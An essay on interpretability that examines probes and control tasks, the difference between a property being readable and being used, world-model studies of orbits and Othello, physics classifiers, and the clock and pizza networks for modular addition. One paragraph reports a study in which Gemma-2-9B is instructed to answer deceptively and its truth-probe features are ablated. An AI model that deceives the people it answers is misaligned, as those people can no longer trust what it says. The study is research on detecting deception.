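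Suppose a probe predicts from a language model's activations whether each word is a noun, a verb or something else. Many words nearly always belong to one class, so the probe can score well by recognising each word and memorising its class. Hewitt and Liang introduced a control for this in 2019, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) describes and applies it. The control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random class, so that "table" might count as a verb wherever it occurs. A second probe learns these random classes from the same activations. Selectivity is the first probe's score minus the second's. If it is close to zero, the first probe may have only memorised each word's class.

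A probe's selectivity does not show whether the model needs the property. Ravichander and colleagues (2021) showed that a probe can score highly for properties that a model does not need for its task. To test whether a model uses a property, Elazar and colleagues (2021) used a linear probe to find the directions that encode it, deleted those directions from the activations, and measured how the model's performance changed. As *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result, how well a probe could read a property did not reliably indicate how much the property mattered for the task.

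Removing a property is difficult. Tiwari and colleagues cite a later paper by Canby and colleagues, who require that such an intervention remove the whole property and leave unrelated information alone. If part of the property remains, the model may still use it, so finding no change in behaviour is weak evidence that the model doesn't rely on the property. If other information is removed too, any change in behaviour may come from that loss instead.

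A probe can also get the right answer by elimination. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, looked for evidence that a language model choosing a path through a simple symbolic world also represents the path it does not take. In one version of the experiment, a probe could potentially work out the unchosen path just by identifying the chosen one. Sion then built pairs of worlds that kept the choice and the candidates the same but changed which unchosen candidate led onward. On these pairs, the probe was right 52.1% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from the 50% expected by chance. This result removes the reason for thinking that the model represents the unchosen path, though another probe might still succeed.

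### Readable properties that matter little

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) used an encoding probe, which reverses an ordinary probe by predicting activations from known properties. They fitted a linear regression to about 230,000 activations of wav2vec2, a speech model, using acoustic measurements, speech sounds, speaker identity, grammar and word meaning as predictors. They recorded the share of variance left unexplained (1 − R²), then refitted the regression without one group of properties. The rise in unexplained variance measures what that group contributes beyond the others.

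With ordinary probes, Shen and colleagues identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. These percentages are not comparable because the two tasks differ in difficulty, so they do not show that the model mainly represents speakers. With the encoding probe, leaving out speech sounds raised the unexplained variance more than leaving out the speaker did, which suggests that the model represents speech sounds more strongly.

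The contrast was sharper after the researchers fine-tuned the model to identify speakers. In its top layers, the regression explained almost nothing without speaker identity, while leaving out speech sounds made little difference. Yet an ordinary probe still recognised speech sounds in those layers well above the baseline. The encoding probe also provides another way to control for memorised words. In BERT, a text model, adding grammar to the regression helped it predict activations even when it already included a description of each word, so the model's encoding of grammar was not just a by-product of encoding words.

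However, a property can account for much of the variance in a layer without affecting the output. In network B, the address accounts for half of the variance in the hidden layer if both inputs vary equally, but it has no effect on the output. A property could also account for very little variance and determine every output. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method is observational, and that a property described by more variables may appear to contribute more.

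Tiwari and colleagues did intervene. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, to answer "True" or "False" deceptively when given factual statements. They also used an existing linear probe that predicts from the model's activations whether a statement is true. With a sparse autoencoder, they divided the activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features twice, first by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and then by how much a small change in each would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

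They then removed groups of features of equal size and counted how often the model's answer flipped.

| | In both rankings | In the probe's ranking only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 13–27% | 6% | 1% |
| Average over five random seeds | 10.5% | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| Statements not used for the rankings | 12.2% | 8.5% | 1.0% |

The features in both rankings unsurprisingly had the largest effect, since the researchers had selected them partly for their influence on the output. The gap was also much narrower on new statements. A comparison that selected features without regard to their influence is more informative. Choosing features by both their activity and their alignment with the probe, rather than by alignment alone, raised the share of flipped answers from 6.1% to 17.6%. So the probe contained information about what the model used, but its direction alone was a poor way to extract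 it.

Even the effective removals did not make the model more truthful. Of 800 answers, 86 changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way. The removed features seem to have pushed the model towards saying "True", so the label "truth probe" may be slightly misleading.

### Readable first, causal later?

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tracked this gap through training in six sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints (copies saved during training). Xun tested each size at eight checkpoints on four types of task, measuring how well a linear probe could read a target variable from the activations and how well the model's own output scores reflected the right answer. Both measurements run from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). Xun also pushed the activations along the probe's direction to test whether this raised the right answer's score more than pushes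 in random directions did.

The probe scored at least 0.99 in every model by step 1,000 of 143,000. The outputs took much longer to improve. In the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, their score rose from 0.52 to 0.91, passing 0.9 only at the last checkpoint. Pushing along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, it lowered the right answer's score. It helped only once, in the largest model at step 8,000, and the effect was gone by step 16,000.

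According to Xun's subtitle, internal representations become readable before they become causal. The data support the claim that they become readable better than the claim that they become causal, since the probe's direction hardly ever became causal. About two of the 48 comparisons would cross the threshold of two standard deviations by chance, so the single positive result is weak evidence. Xun also makes no claim about the timing of that result.

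The null results are inconclusive. In the two largest models, a random push typically moved the answer score by about 0.03, while the largest effect of the probe's direction in any model was 0.016. The test could easily have missed effects of that size. Xun also tried only one direction at one layer for each task, so the models may have used the same variable through another direction or layer. And a probe that is nearly perfect after less than 1% of training may be detecting something simple that the model passes on from the prompt, much as network B passes on the address.

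Wang and colleagues reached a different conclusion with two of the same models. They found the directions that probes used to read each of 12 linguistic properties, such as part of speech. They then measured how much of the loss gradient lay in those directions, compared with random directions, and subtracted the same quantity for the control task. A positive result means that next-word predictions are unusually sensitive to changes in those directions. In the 1-billion-parameter model, 90% of the measurements were positive from step 64 onwards.

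The first peak in this sensitivity also came before the steepest rise in selectivity for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 of the 12 in the larger one. For part of speech, sensitivity then declined while the probe's score stayed high. The two studies measured different things, and sensitivity to small changes does not prove that a model uses a property. But part of speech helps to predict the next word in almost any text, whereas Xun's variables came from artificial tasks. Whether a model uses a readable direction may depend largely on whether the property was useful for what the model was trained to do.

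### A model that predicts orbits

A model might encode and use X without applying it to anything new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) designed a test of how a model generalises, called an inductive bias probe. They fine-tune copies of the model on small new datasets and examine how the copies extend what they learn to other inputs, whereas an ordinary probe reads the model's activations.

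Vafa and colleagues' main case is planetary motion. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets follow ellipses with the Sun at one focus, which is enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to many other problems. The researchers wanted to find out whether a model trained only to predict positions would arrive at something like Newton's law.

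They simulated 10 million sequences of orbits, each from a different solar system with up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months. They then trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Judged only by how well its predictions fit, the model had learned planetary motion. Its R² was above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not trained on. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position.

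In Newtonian mechanics, the next position depends on the state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. The researchers created 100 datasets of 100 examples each, using a different linear function of the state as the target in each dataset, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each one. They then checked whether the copies treated orbits in similar states alike, as an "oracle" with direct access to the state did. They did not score the copies for accuracy on other inputs, because many functions can fit a hundred examples. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

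A second test used force, which follows from the state by Newton's law:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the orbits of our solar system, giving it the true force vector at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems. To find the law its predictions implied, they used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include distance, and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

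The result also held in a simpler set-up with only two bodies of similar mass, where the formula was F ∝ m₁/eʳ. The researchers also gave a smaller version of the force task to three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They provided the positions in a solar system and the force at 10 of 450 points, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions were poor, although their training text would have included plenty of physics.

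The strange formulas are not good evidence that the model had learned strange laws. Symbolic regression returns its best formula even when the predictions follow no simple law, and five unrelated formulas suggest that these predictions followed none. The comparison with the oracle is also less decisive than it looks. For the force task, the oracle predicted from the two most similar states in the data, so its success shows only that the examples were sufficient for a method that already has the state. Fine-tuning could still fail in a transformer that encodes the state somewhere in its activations.

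### Two replies to the orbit study

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the way the original model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. The model starts with an unrelated random vector for each token, so it has to learn from the data that neighbouring bins are close together. In the published model, Liu and colleagues found that a linear readout of these vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred set of clusters. They argue that a model can't work out distances, let alone forces, without accurate positions.

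They trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the past positions so that the models would learn to cope with their own errors. They then varied the context length (the number of past positions available) and used linear probes to look for forces and for the parameters of an ellipse.

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for ellipse parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
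| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues describe the transformer given two positions as Newtonian and the one given a hundred as Keplerian. They regard the Keplerian physics as shallower, but the Keplerian model made better long-range predictions because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise.

But their evidence for the Newtonian model concerns encoding, and in this set-up the force is almost part of the answer. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

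rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + aΔt²

where a is the acceleration, or force per unit of mass. The model receives rₜ and rₜ₋₁ as inputs, so to predict the next position accurately it has to supply the last term. It would be surprising if a probe could not find it. The star's gravity was also the same in every simulation, whereas the original model had to deal with different masses. Linear probes can't settle whether the new models would carry Newton's law over to other tasks.

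Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that testing a model by fine-tuning it can destroy the knowledge the test is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained model unchanged and fitted only a linear probe to its activations. On solar systems outside the range of the training data, the probe recovered the inverse-square pattern of gravity with a correlation above 0.90. When they fine-tuned the model instead, the correlation was about 0.05.

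They trace the loss to the model's deeper layers. During fine-tuning, these layers stopped tracking quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and the model came to rely on constants such as mass. This agrees well with the formulas Vafa and colleagues found, three of which contain a mass and no distance. Fine-tuning can also make a model seem to have learned more from its original training than it did. In a simulation of a supernova, the original model predicted badly, but fine-tuning produced high accuracy on the physical quantity under test, presumably because the model learned it from the new examples.

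The two replies do not fit together perfectly. Liu and colleagues found poor positions in the original model's input vectors, whereas Internò and colleagues found usable information about force in the activations of their replication. Both could be right if later layers make up for the poor input vectors. Neither reply shows that the original model would have generalised in line with Newton's law. If Internò and colleagues are right, the model encoded the force and fine-tuning failed to use it. That failure, whatever its cause, is a reason for concern for anyone who wants to adapt the model to new physics problems, but it doesn't show that the original training left the force out of the model.

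### How much depends on the new task

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello, a game in which two players place pieces on a board of 64 squares. In 2023, Li and colleagues reported that a model trained on lists of moves encodes the position on the board, and they intervened on its activations to test whether this encoding affects its output. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer that chose a legal move 99.9% of the time, then fine-tuned copies of it on datasets that gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1. A copy that relies on the board position should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same position.

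The transformer scored 0.70 out of 1 for treating identical positions alike and 0.62 for telling different positions apart. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same measures. The trained transformer had particular trouble telling apart positions that allowed the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned models to reproduce the board, the boards they produced were often wrong but still allowed the correct set of legal moves. These models seem to have learned enough about the board to find the legal moves, which is all their training required.

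In the same paper, however, the trained transformer reached 95.6% accuracy and the untrained one 75.4% when the new task was to determine which colour had more pieces on the board. The original training had therefore given the model something useful for tasks about the board, even though the results with random labels did not show it.

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, shows how much the choice of task can affect what a model learns. Park trained a transformer on seven kinds of geometry question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. The model received only code numbers for the cities, never their coordinates, but its activations came to form a recognisable map of the world. Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the model on questions about them. Fine-tuning on angle questions let the model answer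 the other kinds of question about the new cities, but fine-tuning on distance questions did not, although the model started with the same map in both cases.

Models with the same accuracy can also differ in how much they improve with further training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares two checkpoints of the language model OLMo that both solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same further training with rewards for correct answers, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. The paper defines a model's reachability as the highest expected performance that a given set of training methods can produce within a given budget.

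Rewards for correct answers could themselves teach the task, a long-standing concern with probes. Mao and colleagues therefore also tried random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are correct. They trained two checkpoints on identical sets of answers with identical random rewards. The later checkpoint started at 13.5% and reached 80% in its best run, but its average gain over 16 runs on that set of answers was only 4.5 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the earlier checkpoint. The averages are the better guide because reachability is defined in terms of expected performance, and because identifying the best run requires the correct answers. They favour the later checkpoint, which suggests it had learned something that made further training more effective.

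A claim that a model will generalise in line with X therefore needs to specify the new task, the data and the training method. Park's model counts as having learned where cities are if the new task is to answer questions about angles, but nobody could have told this from its answers about distance.

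## Whether the two questions are really different

In 2022 Boge argued that a trained network is opaque in two ways, and that people can reduce one kind of opacity without reducing the other. Boge starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, which says that a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of the process that is relevant to knowledge. Someone who uses a computer simulation may not know its programming language, but this rarely affects what they can learn from it, so it doesn't make the simulation opaque.

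For Boge, the process is training. People may not know how training changes the network (how-opacity) or what the network learned, that is, what in the data drives its success (what-opacity). Boge regards how-opacity as a more severe case of a familiar problem, since large simulations are also too complicated to follow step by step. What-opacity is supposed to be peculiar to deep learning. People who write a simulation build their existing ideas about the thing being simulated into the code, whereas a network can find useful features nobody had thought of. Those features are relevant to knowledge because they may point to whatever produced the data.

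Boge then proposes that two features of a process's opacity are independent dimensions if people can address them with disjoint sets of variables that refer to distinct features of the process. Boge cites one study that used measurements of hidden layers to investigate how networks learn, and another that used physical quantities to investigate what they learn. The claim is modest, because Boge allows that many methods reduce both kinds of opacity at once.

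The criterion does not prove much by itself. A thermometer reading and a list of molecular speeds are disjoint sets of variables, but we can learn how hot a gas is from either. Boge can exclude this case by pointing out that the variables must refer to distinct features. But then we must already know that the features are distinct, which the criterion was meant to establish. The case that the two questions differ therefore depends mostly on the studies.

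### What networks find in collision data

Boge's main examples of what-opacity come from particle physics. In *Searching for Exotic Particles in High-Energy Physics with Deep Learning*, Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson (2014) trained classifiers to tell two kinds of simulated collision apart. The signal collisions briefly produced a hypothetical heavy Higgs boson, which decayed into the same kinds of particles as the pair of top quarks in the background collisions.

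The classifiers could receive 21 low-level inputs, mostly momenta of the particles that reach the detector, and seven high-level inputs that physicists calculate from them. The high-level inputs were invariant masses. If a particle decays into B and C, their energies E and momenta p reveal its mass m, in units where the speed of light is 1:

m² = (E_B + E_C)² − |p_B + p_C|²

In signal collisions, some of these masses cluster around the values for the Higgs bosons. Baldi and colleagues scored each classifier by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier ranks a random signal event above a random background event. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

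| | Low-level inputs | High-level inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 0.733 | 0.777 | 0.816 |
| Deep network | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.885 |

The simpler classifiers needed the physicists' help, but adding the masses raised the deep network's score by only 0.005. Baldi and colleagues took this to suggest that deep networks automatically discover the insight in the high-level inputs. The deep network also did better with the low-level inputs than with the masses alone, so the momenta must contain useful information that the masses lack. In a second task, with supersymmetric particles, there was much less to discover. On low-level inputs, the network with one hidden layer scored 0.867 and the deep one 0.872.

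These scores come from separate networks, one for each set of inputs. A network that gains nothing from the masses may have learned to calculate them, or it may have found another combination of momenta that works as well. Baldi and colleagues showed that deep networks can learn to calculate the masses fairly accurately, but they trained those networks specifically to do so. They also found that many of the events the low-level network accepted had masses close to the signal values. This is consistent with the network having learned something like mass, but any good classifier would accept many such events, because signal events have those masses.

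### Removing a variable from the data

Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017), in *What is the Machine Learning?*, took information out instead of adding it. Their method, data planing, gives each training event i a weight

wᵢ = 1 / (C · dσ/dm), evaluated at m = mᵢ

Here m is the variable to remove, dσ/dm is the density of events at a given value of m, and C is a constant. Suppose 80% of the signal events have a high mass and 20% a low one. The high-mass events get a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and the low-mass events get 1/0.2 = 5, so the two groups have equal total weight. After the background is weighted the same way, mass no longer helps to separate signal from background. Chang and colleagues then trained new networks on the weighted events and measured how far the AUC fell.

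The first test used artificial points in three dimensions, where the signal was denser inside a cylinder around the z-axis and its density also changed steadily along that axis. The next test used a hypothetical heavy particle, the Z′, that decays into an electron and a positron. The background was electron–positron pairs from photons. In one version, the Z′ interacted equally with left-handed and right-handed particles, so only its mass distinguished it from the background.

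| Signal | Variable removed | AUC, linear network | AUC, deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points | None | 0.613 | 0.812 |
| Artificial points | Distance from the z-axis | 0.610 | 0.610 |
| Artificial points | Distance and z | 0.508 | 0.500 |
| Symmetric Z′ | None | 0.746 | 0.989 |
| Symmetric Z′ | Mass | 0.506 | 0.494 |

Removing the distance from the axis eliminated the deep network's advantage over the linear one, because the remaining difference along z was linear. For the symmetric Z′, removing the mass reduced both networks to chance performance. When the Z′ interacted only with left-handed particles, a linear network still scored 0.627 without the mass. Plots of the remaining differences suggested that rapidity, a measure of motion along the beam, might matter. Also removing the difference between the electron's and the positron's rapidity reduced the linear network's score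 to 0.524 and a deep network's to 0.532.

The low scores in the table belong to new networks, which Chang and colleagues trained on data without the variable, so planing does not establish what a particular network had learned from the original data. Boge and Mosig (2025), however, say in *Put it to the Test* that planing explained which information the model was exploiting, though not how.

For example, suppose the training data for the earlier loan networks now contain some exceptions, so that 90% of the approved applicants have the input (1, 1) and 10% have (−1, −1), with the proportions reversed for refused applicants. Sorting applicants by the average of the two numbers, as network A does, is then exactly as accurate as sorting them by the first number alone, as network B does. Planing away the address would weight the applicants so that each class contained equal parts of (1, 1) and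 (−1, −1), and any network trained on the weighted data would do no better than chance. This drop in accuracy would not show that the original network used the address, because the original could be network B, which ignores it, and planing away the repayment record would produce the same drop.

Strictly speaking, planing measures what can be learned from the data. Chang and colleagues connect this to trained networks by assuming that a deep enough network with ample training uses all the available information. They checked this assumption by adding the mass to the deep network's inputs, which raised its AUC only from 0.9885 to 0.9890. For the symmetric Z′, this is fairly convincing. If mass is the only real difference between signal and background, the best possible classifier ranks events solely by the probability that they are signal given their mass, and a network that is almost as good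 must rank most events in nearly the same way. This conclusion applies to the original network's outputs, at least for collisions like those in the data, but leaves open whether any internal feature represents mass.

A more direct approach is to examine one trained network's outputs. *Learning Multivariate New Physics* (2019) describes a network whose output f(x) estimates the logarithm of the ratio between how common events like x are in the data and how common they are in a reference sample. The researchers weighted each reference event by e^f(x) and plotted the result against the mass of a pair of muons. When the data contained a Z′, the plot had a peak at the right mass. This showed what that network had learned about mass and required no retraining, but someone had to think of plotting mass.

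### How a network learns, whatever it learns

Boge's example for how-opacity is *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017). Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby treated each hidden layer as a single variable T and tracked its mutual information with the input X, written I(X;T), and with the correct label Y, written I(T;Y), through training. Their networks had up to seven hidden layers and classified 4,096 possible inputs. To calculate the mutual information, they sorted each neuron's activation into 30 bins.

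Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found two phases of training. In a short fitting phase, the layers gained information about the label. In a much longer compression phase, the layers lost information about the input while keeping what they needed for the label. The two researchers believed this compression was largely why deep networks generalise.

The method's two quantities stay the same under any reversible transformation of a layer, "even if the individual neurons encode entirely different features of the input". The method therefore can't be used to identify which features a network learned, which makes it a good example for Boge's purpose.

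Later work cast doubt on the findings. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, pointed out that in a network with continuous activations and no noise, the mutual information between a layer and the input is generally infinite. The earlier finite values came from sorting the activations into bins, which are not part of the network. The original networks also used the tanh function, which flattens out near −1 and 1, so as the weights grow during training, more activations land in the outermost bins and the calculated information falls. When Saxe and colleagues replaced tanh with the more common ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, the hidden layers showed no compression phase. They also found that networks could generalise without compressing and compress without generalising.

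But compression is not always a product of the bins. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided the problem of infinite information by using neurons that output only 0 or 1. They trained 375 networks and measured only layers small enough for reliable estimates, about ten neurons with 10,000 samples. In a large majority of the experiments, information about the input ended at least 25% below its peak, but stronger compression did not consistently go with better accuracy on new data. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, report the two-phase pattern in the pre-training of OLMo2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. Smaller models struggled to compress late in training.

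Boge knew of the criticism by Saxe and colleagues but thought it did not affect the argument, which seems mostly right. If the bins created the phases, the original study explained less about learning than it appeared to. But Saxe and colleagues also explain something about how networks learn, by tracing the fall in measured information to growing weights and flat activation functions. They do this without mentioning what the networks learned, so Boge could have cited their work instead.

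The two sets of variables are harder to separate in other experiments. Saxe and colleagues also trained networks on inputs with a relevant part and an irrelevant part. Information about the irrelevant part fell at the same time as information about the relevant part rose, rather than in a separate phase. This finding concerns how networks learn, but the researchers could make it only because they knew which part of the input was relevant. Conklin and colleagues used one measure, mutual information, for both purposes. With the words of a text as labels, it traced the course of training. With labels for which responses people preferred, it measured how much information about preferences a model held, and this predicted benchmark performance across 47 models (r = 0.76). Neither result refutes Boge, whose criterion requires only that disjoint variables can suffice, but both suggest that researchers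 often learn more by combining the variables.

Independence here also concerns what people can find out. Someone could have a full record of a large model's training and still have no idea what its billions of final weights encode. In the network itself, learned content is not independent of the learning process, since that record includes the finished network.

### Same answers, different procedures

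Even if Boge's argument succeeds, it only distinguishes learned content from the learning process. How-opacity concerns training, and a response comes after training, so distinguishing learned content from the explanation of a single response requires a further argument. Networks that do clock arithmetic are a good case to examine for such an argument.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on addition modulo 59, which works like adding hours on a clock with 59 hours. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1. The networks learned to place the numbers on circles, giving each number a the coordinates (cos wa, sin wa), where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers or a multiple of it. They then computed the answer from these coordinates by one of two procedures.

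In the clock procedure, a network multiplies coordinates in a way that adds the two angles. Each candidate answer c then gets the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is the right answer. In the pizza procedure, a network averages the two points instead, which gives a point inside the circle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out the algebra. The average of the two points is

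cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

Its direction depends on half the sum, and the next layer doubles the angle. The score for c is then

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor doesn't depend on c, so the right answer still gets the highest score unless the factor is zero. But the factor does depend on how far apart the two numbers are. On a 12-hour clock with a single circle, where w is 30°, the right answers get these scores:

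| Sum | Clock procedure | Pizza procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 + 5 = 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 + 6 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 9 + 3 = 12 | 1 | 0 |

The pizza procedure fails for 9 and 3 because they are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle. No two numbers are exactly opposite on a 59-hour clock, but some come close. The networks therefore use several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle is usually not nearly opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, it was 91.4%.

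"The Clock and the Pizza" identified the procedures partly from the models' scores. In a transformer with its attention fixed, the score for the right answer depended on the difference between the two numbers being added. After a circle was isolated, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, and the clock formula about 75%. In a standard transformer, the score did not depend on the difference, and the model's behavior matched the clock procedure.

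Even if a clock network and a pizza network both get every sum right, they have learned different procedures. That difference alone does not distinguish describing what a model learned from explaining its responses, because an explanation that traces the activations for 10 + 3 would also differ between the two networks.

For the sum 5 + 5, the two formulas agree on the score of every candidate answer, not just the right one. One correct explanation of the response is that the answer is 10 rather than 11 because the second number is 5 rather than 6. This explanation passes Woodward's minimal test, holds for both networks, and requires no knowledge of which procedure either one learned. So people can explain at least some responses without knowing what the model learned.

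A description of everything training put into a network can also include parts that an explanation of almost any of its responses could leave out. For example, Zhong and colleagues saw three further circles in the pizza network's representation of the numbers. These circles played no significant part in the final predictions, and on their own they reached only 16.7% accuracy, compared with 99.7% for the three main circles. They were probably left over from an earlier stage of training.

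The clock and pizza networks may not have learned different things. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. According to this theorem, certain sets of remainders are enough to identify a number. For example, 11 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 5. In one pizza network, a group of neurons narrowed the answer down to numbers about four apart. Other groups did the same at other spacings, and together the groups singled out one answer. A clock network showed the same pattern.

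On this account, the two networks learned the same procedure but carry it out in different ways. The difference is still real, because it predicts which sums get low scores and which errors appear when someone removes circles. So the answer to "what did the network learn?" depends on how much detail we want.

These networks also show that what-opacity is ambiguous. Zhong and colleagues found that changing a network's width, attention strength or starting weights could lead it to learn a different procedure from the same training set. Both procedures succeed because of the same fact about the data, that the answer depends only on the sum. Someone could know this fact, and so have no what-opacity in one sense, without knowing whether a given network had learned the clock or the pizza procedure.

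### Rival ways of dividing opacity

Other philosophers divide the subject differently, and their terms do not line up with Boge's.

| | Why this output for this input | What the network learned | How training produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boge | No separate term | What-opacity | How-opacity |
| Søgaard | Inference-opacity | No separate term | Training-opacity |
| Stein and Raidl | Prediction opacity | Prediction opacity | Learning opacity |

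Anders Søgaard calls a network inference-opaque if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. He calls it training-opaque if they can't say how its parameters came from its training data. Søgaard argues that size alone can make a model inference-opaque without making it training-opaque. A naive Bayes classifier sorts texts by combining, for each word, the probability of that word in each class. Anyone can calculate each probability by counting words in the training data. But if there are a million probabilities, nobody can grasp how they together determine the class of a long text.

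This example separates the two questions more cleanly than Boge's, since it doesn't depend on a dispute about what a study really showed. But it separates responses from the learning process and leaves out what the network learned. The words "in general" make this omission easy to miss, because knowing why a network responds as it does in general already involves knowing a good deal about what it learned. A loan applicant, by contrast, needs to know only about one case.

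Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, treat the two questions as one more openly. Their abstract describes the opacity of predictions as not knowing the reasons for them, while their introduction defines it as not knowing which real-world patterns the trained network encodes. These differ in the two-weight example, because we can know that network A encodes the average of its inputs without looking at any particular applicant, and we can work out how a change of address would alter one decision without knowing the rule for the others.

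Stein and Raidl are mainly interested in learning opacity, which they define as a lack of understanding of how the weights change during training. They compare training to complex systems in nature and trace the opacity to three properties: sensitivity to the starting weights, feedback between successive updates, and sensitivity to the training data. Because removing these properties would change how networks learn, they suspect that some of the opacity is permanent. Even if they are right, people can still investigate what a network learned without first understanding how it learned it.

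Gim keeps Boge's terms but seems to stretch how-opacity to cover the computation of a response as well as the learning process. Gim also concludes that if trust is to rest on explanations in a strong sense, people need access to the learned structures that produce the outputs, not just a record of reliable predictions. For example, someone who tested the pizza network restricted to one circle only on sums of numbers close together could wrongly judge it very reliable.

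### Is learned content just a summary of behaviour?

Someone might object that once we have explained a network's behaviour, there is nothing further to discover about what it learned, because "It learned the pizza procedure" is simply the description that best explains that behaviour. This is a serious objection, because researchers do use behaviour as evidence for what a network learned, and a claim about what it learned would be hard to take seriously if it made no difference to any behaviour.

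The objection is weak if "behaviour" means only the final answers, because the clock and pizza networks would then have learned the same thing, and we couldn't explain why one of them gives lower scores to numbers that are far apart. The objection is stronger if behaviour includes all the scores. A 59-hour clock has 59 × 59 × 59, or 205,379, combinations of two numbers and a candidate answer. A short formula that accounts for nearly all the variance in their scores is about the best evidence that behaviour can provide.

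But the formula explains a pattern across many inputs, which no explanation of a single response does. For one particular pair, the network gave a low score to the right answer because the two numbers were far apart on the circle. The scores rise and fall with distance for all pairs because the network averages points on a circle. The formula would explain this pattern even if learned content were nothing more than whatever best explains behaviour, so the objector can be right about what content is and the two questions would still be different.

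A drawback of this reply is that it makes the difference between the questions look like one of scope, as if enough explanations of single responses would add up to an account of what the network learned. Sometimes they do, as when researchers sorted heatmaps of horse pictures into clusters and found the copyright tag. But explaining many responses does not show which rule extends to inputs that nobody has tried. In the orbit study, the model's predictions were nearly perfect, but they did not show whether it would generalise in line with Newton's law. There is also not always one best explanation. Méloux and colleagues found tens of thousands of candidate explanations for a tiny network that computed "exclusive or".

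Evidence from inside a network can help with the choice. Zhong and colleagues measured how changing the representation of each number would affect the scores. The two numbers play the same role in the pizza procedure, so the effects should match, but in the clock procedure they generally should not. On average, the effects were 99% similar in the network with fixed attention and 33% similar in the standard one. If an objector counts these measurements as behaviour too, then "behaviour" includes what happens inside the network, and the objector is no longer reducing learned content to responses.

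### Where the answers depend on each other

Although the questions differ, a complete answer to one would often answer the other. If we know that network A averages its inputs, we can work out and explain its output for any applicant. Learned content therefore matters most for response explanations that have to be deep in Woodward's sense. Suppose a pizza network with one circle gets a sum wrong. Attributing part of the error to each number would be misleading, because either number might have produced a correct sum with a different partner. A better explanation is that the two numbers were nearly opposite on the circle. We can also use this explanation to identify other sums the network might get wrong, but giving it requires some knowledge of the network's procedure.

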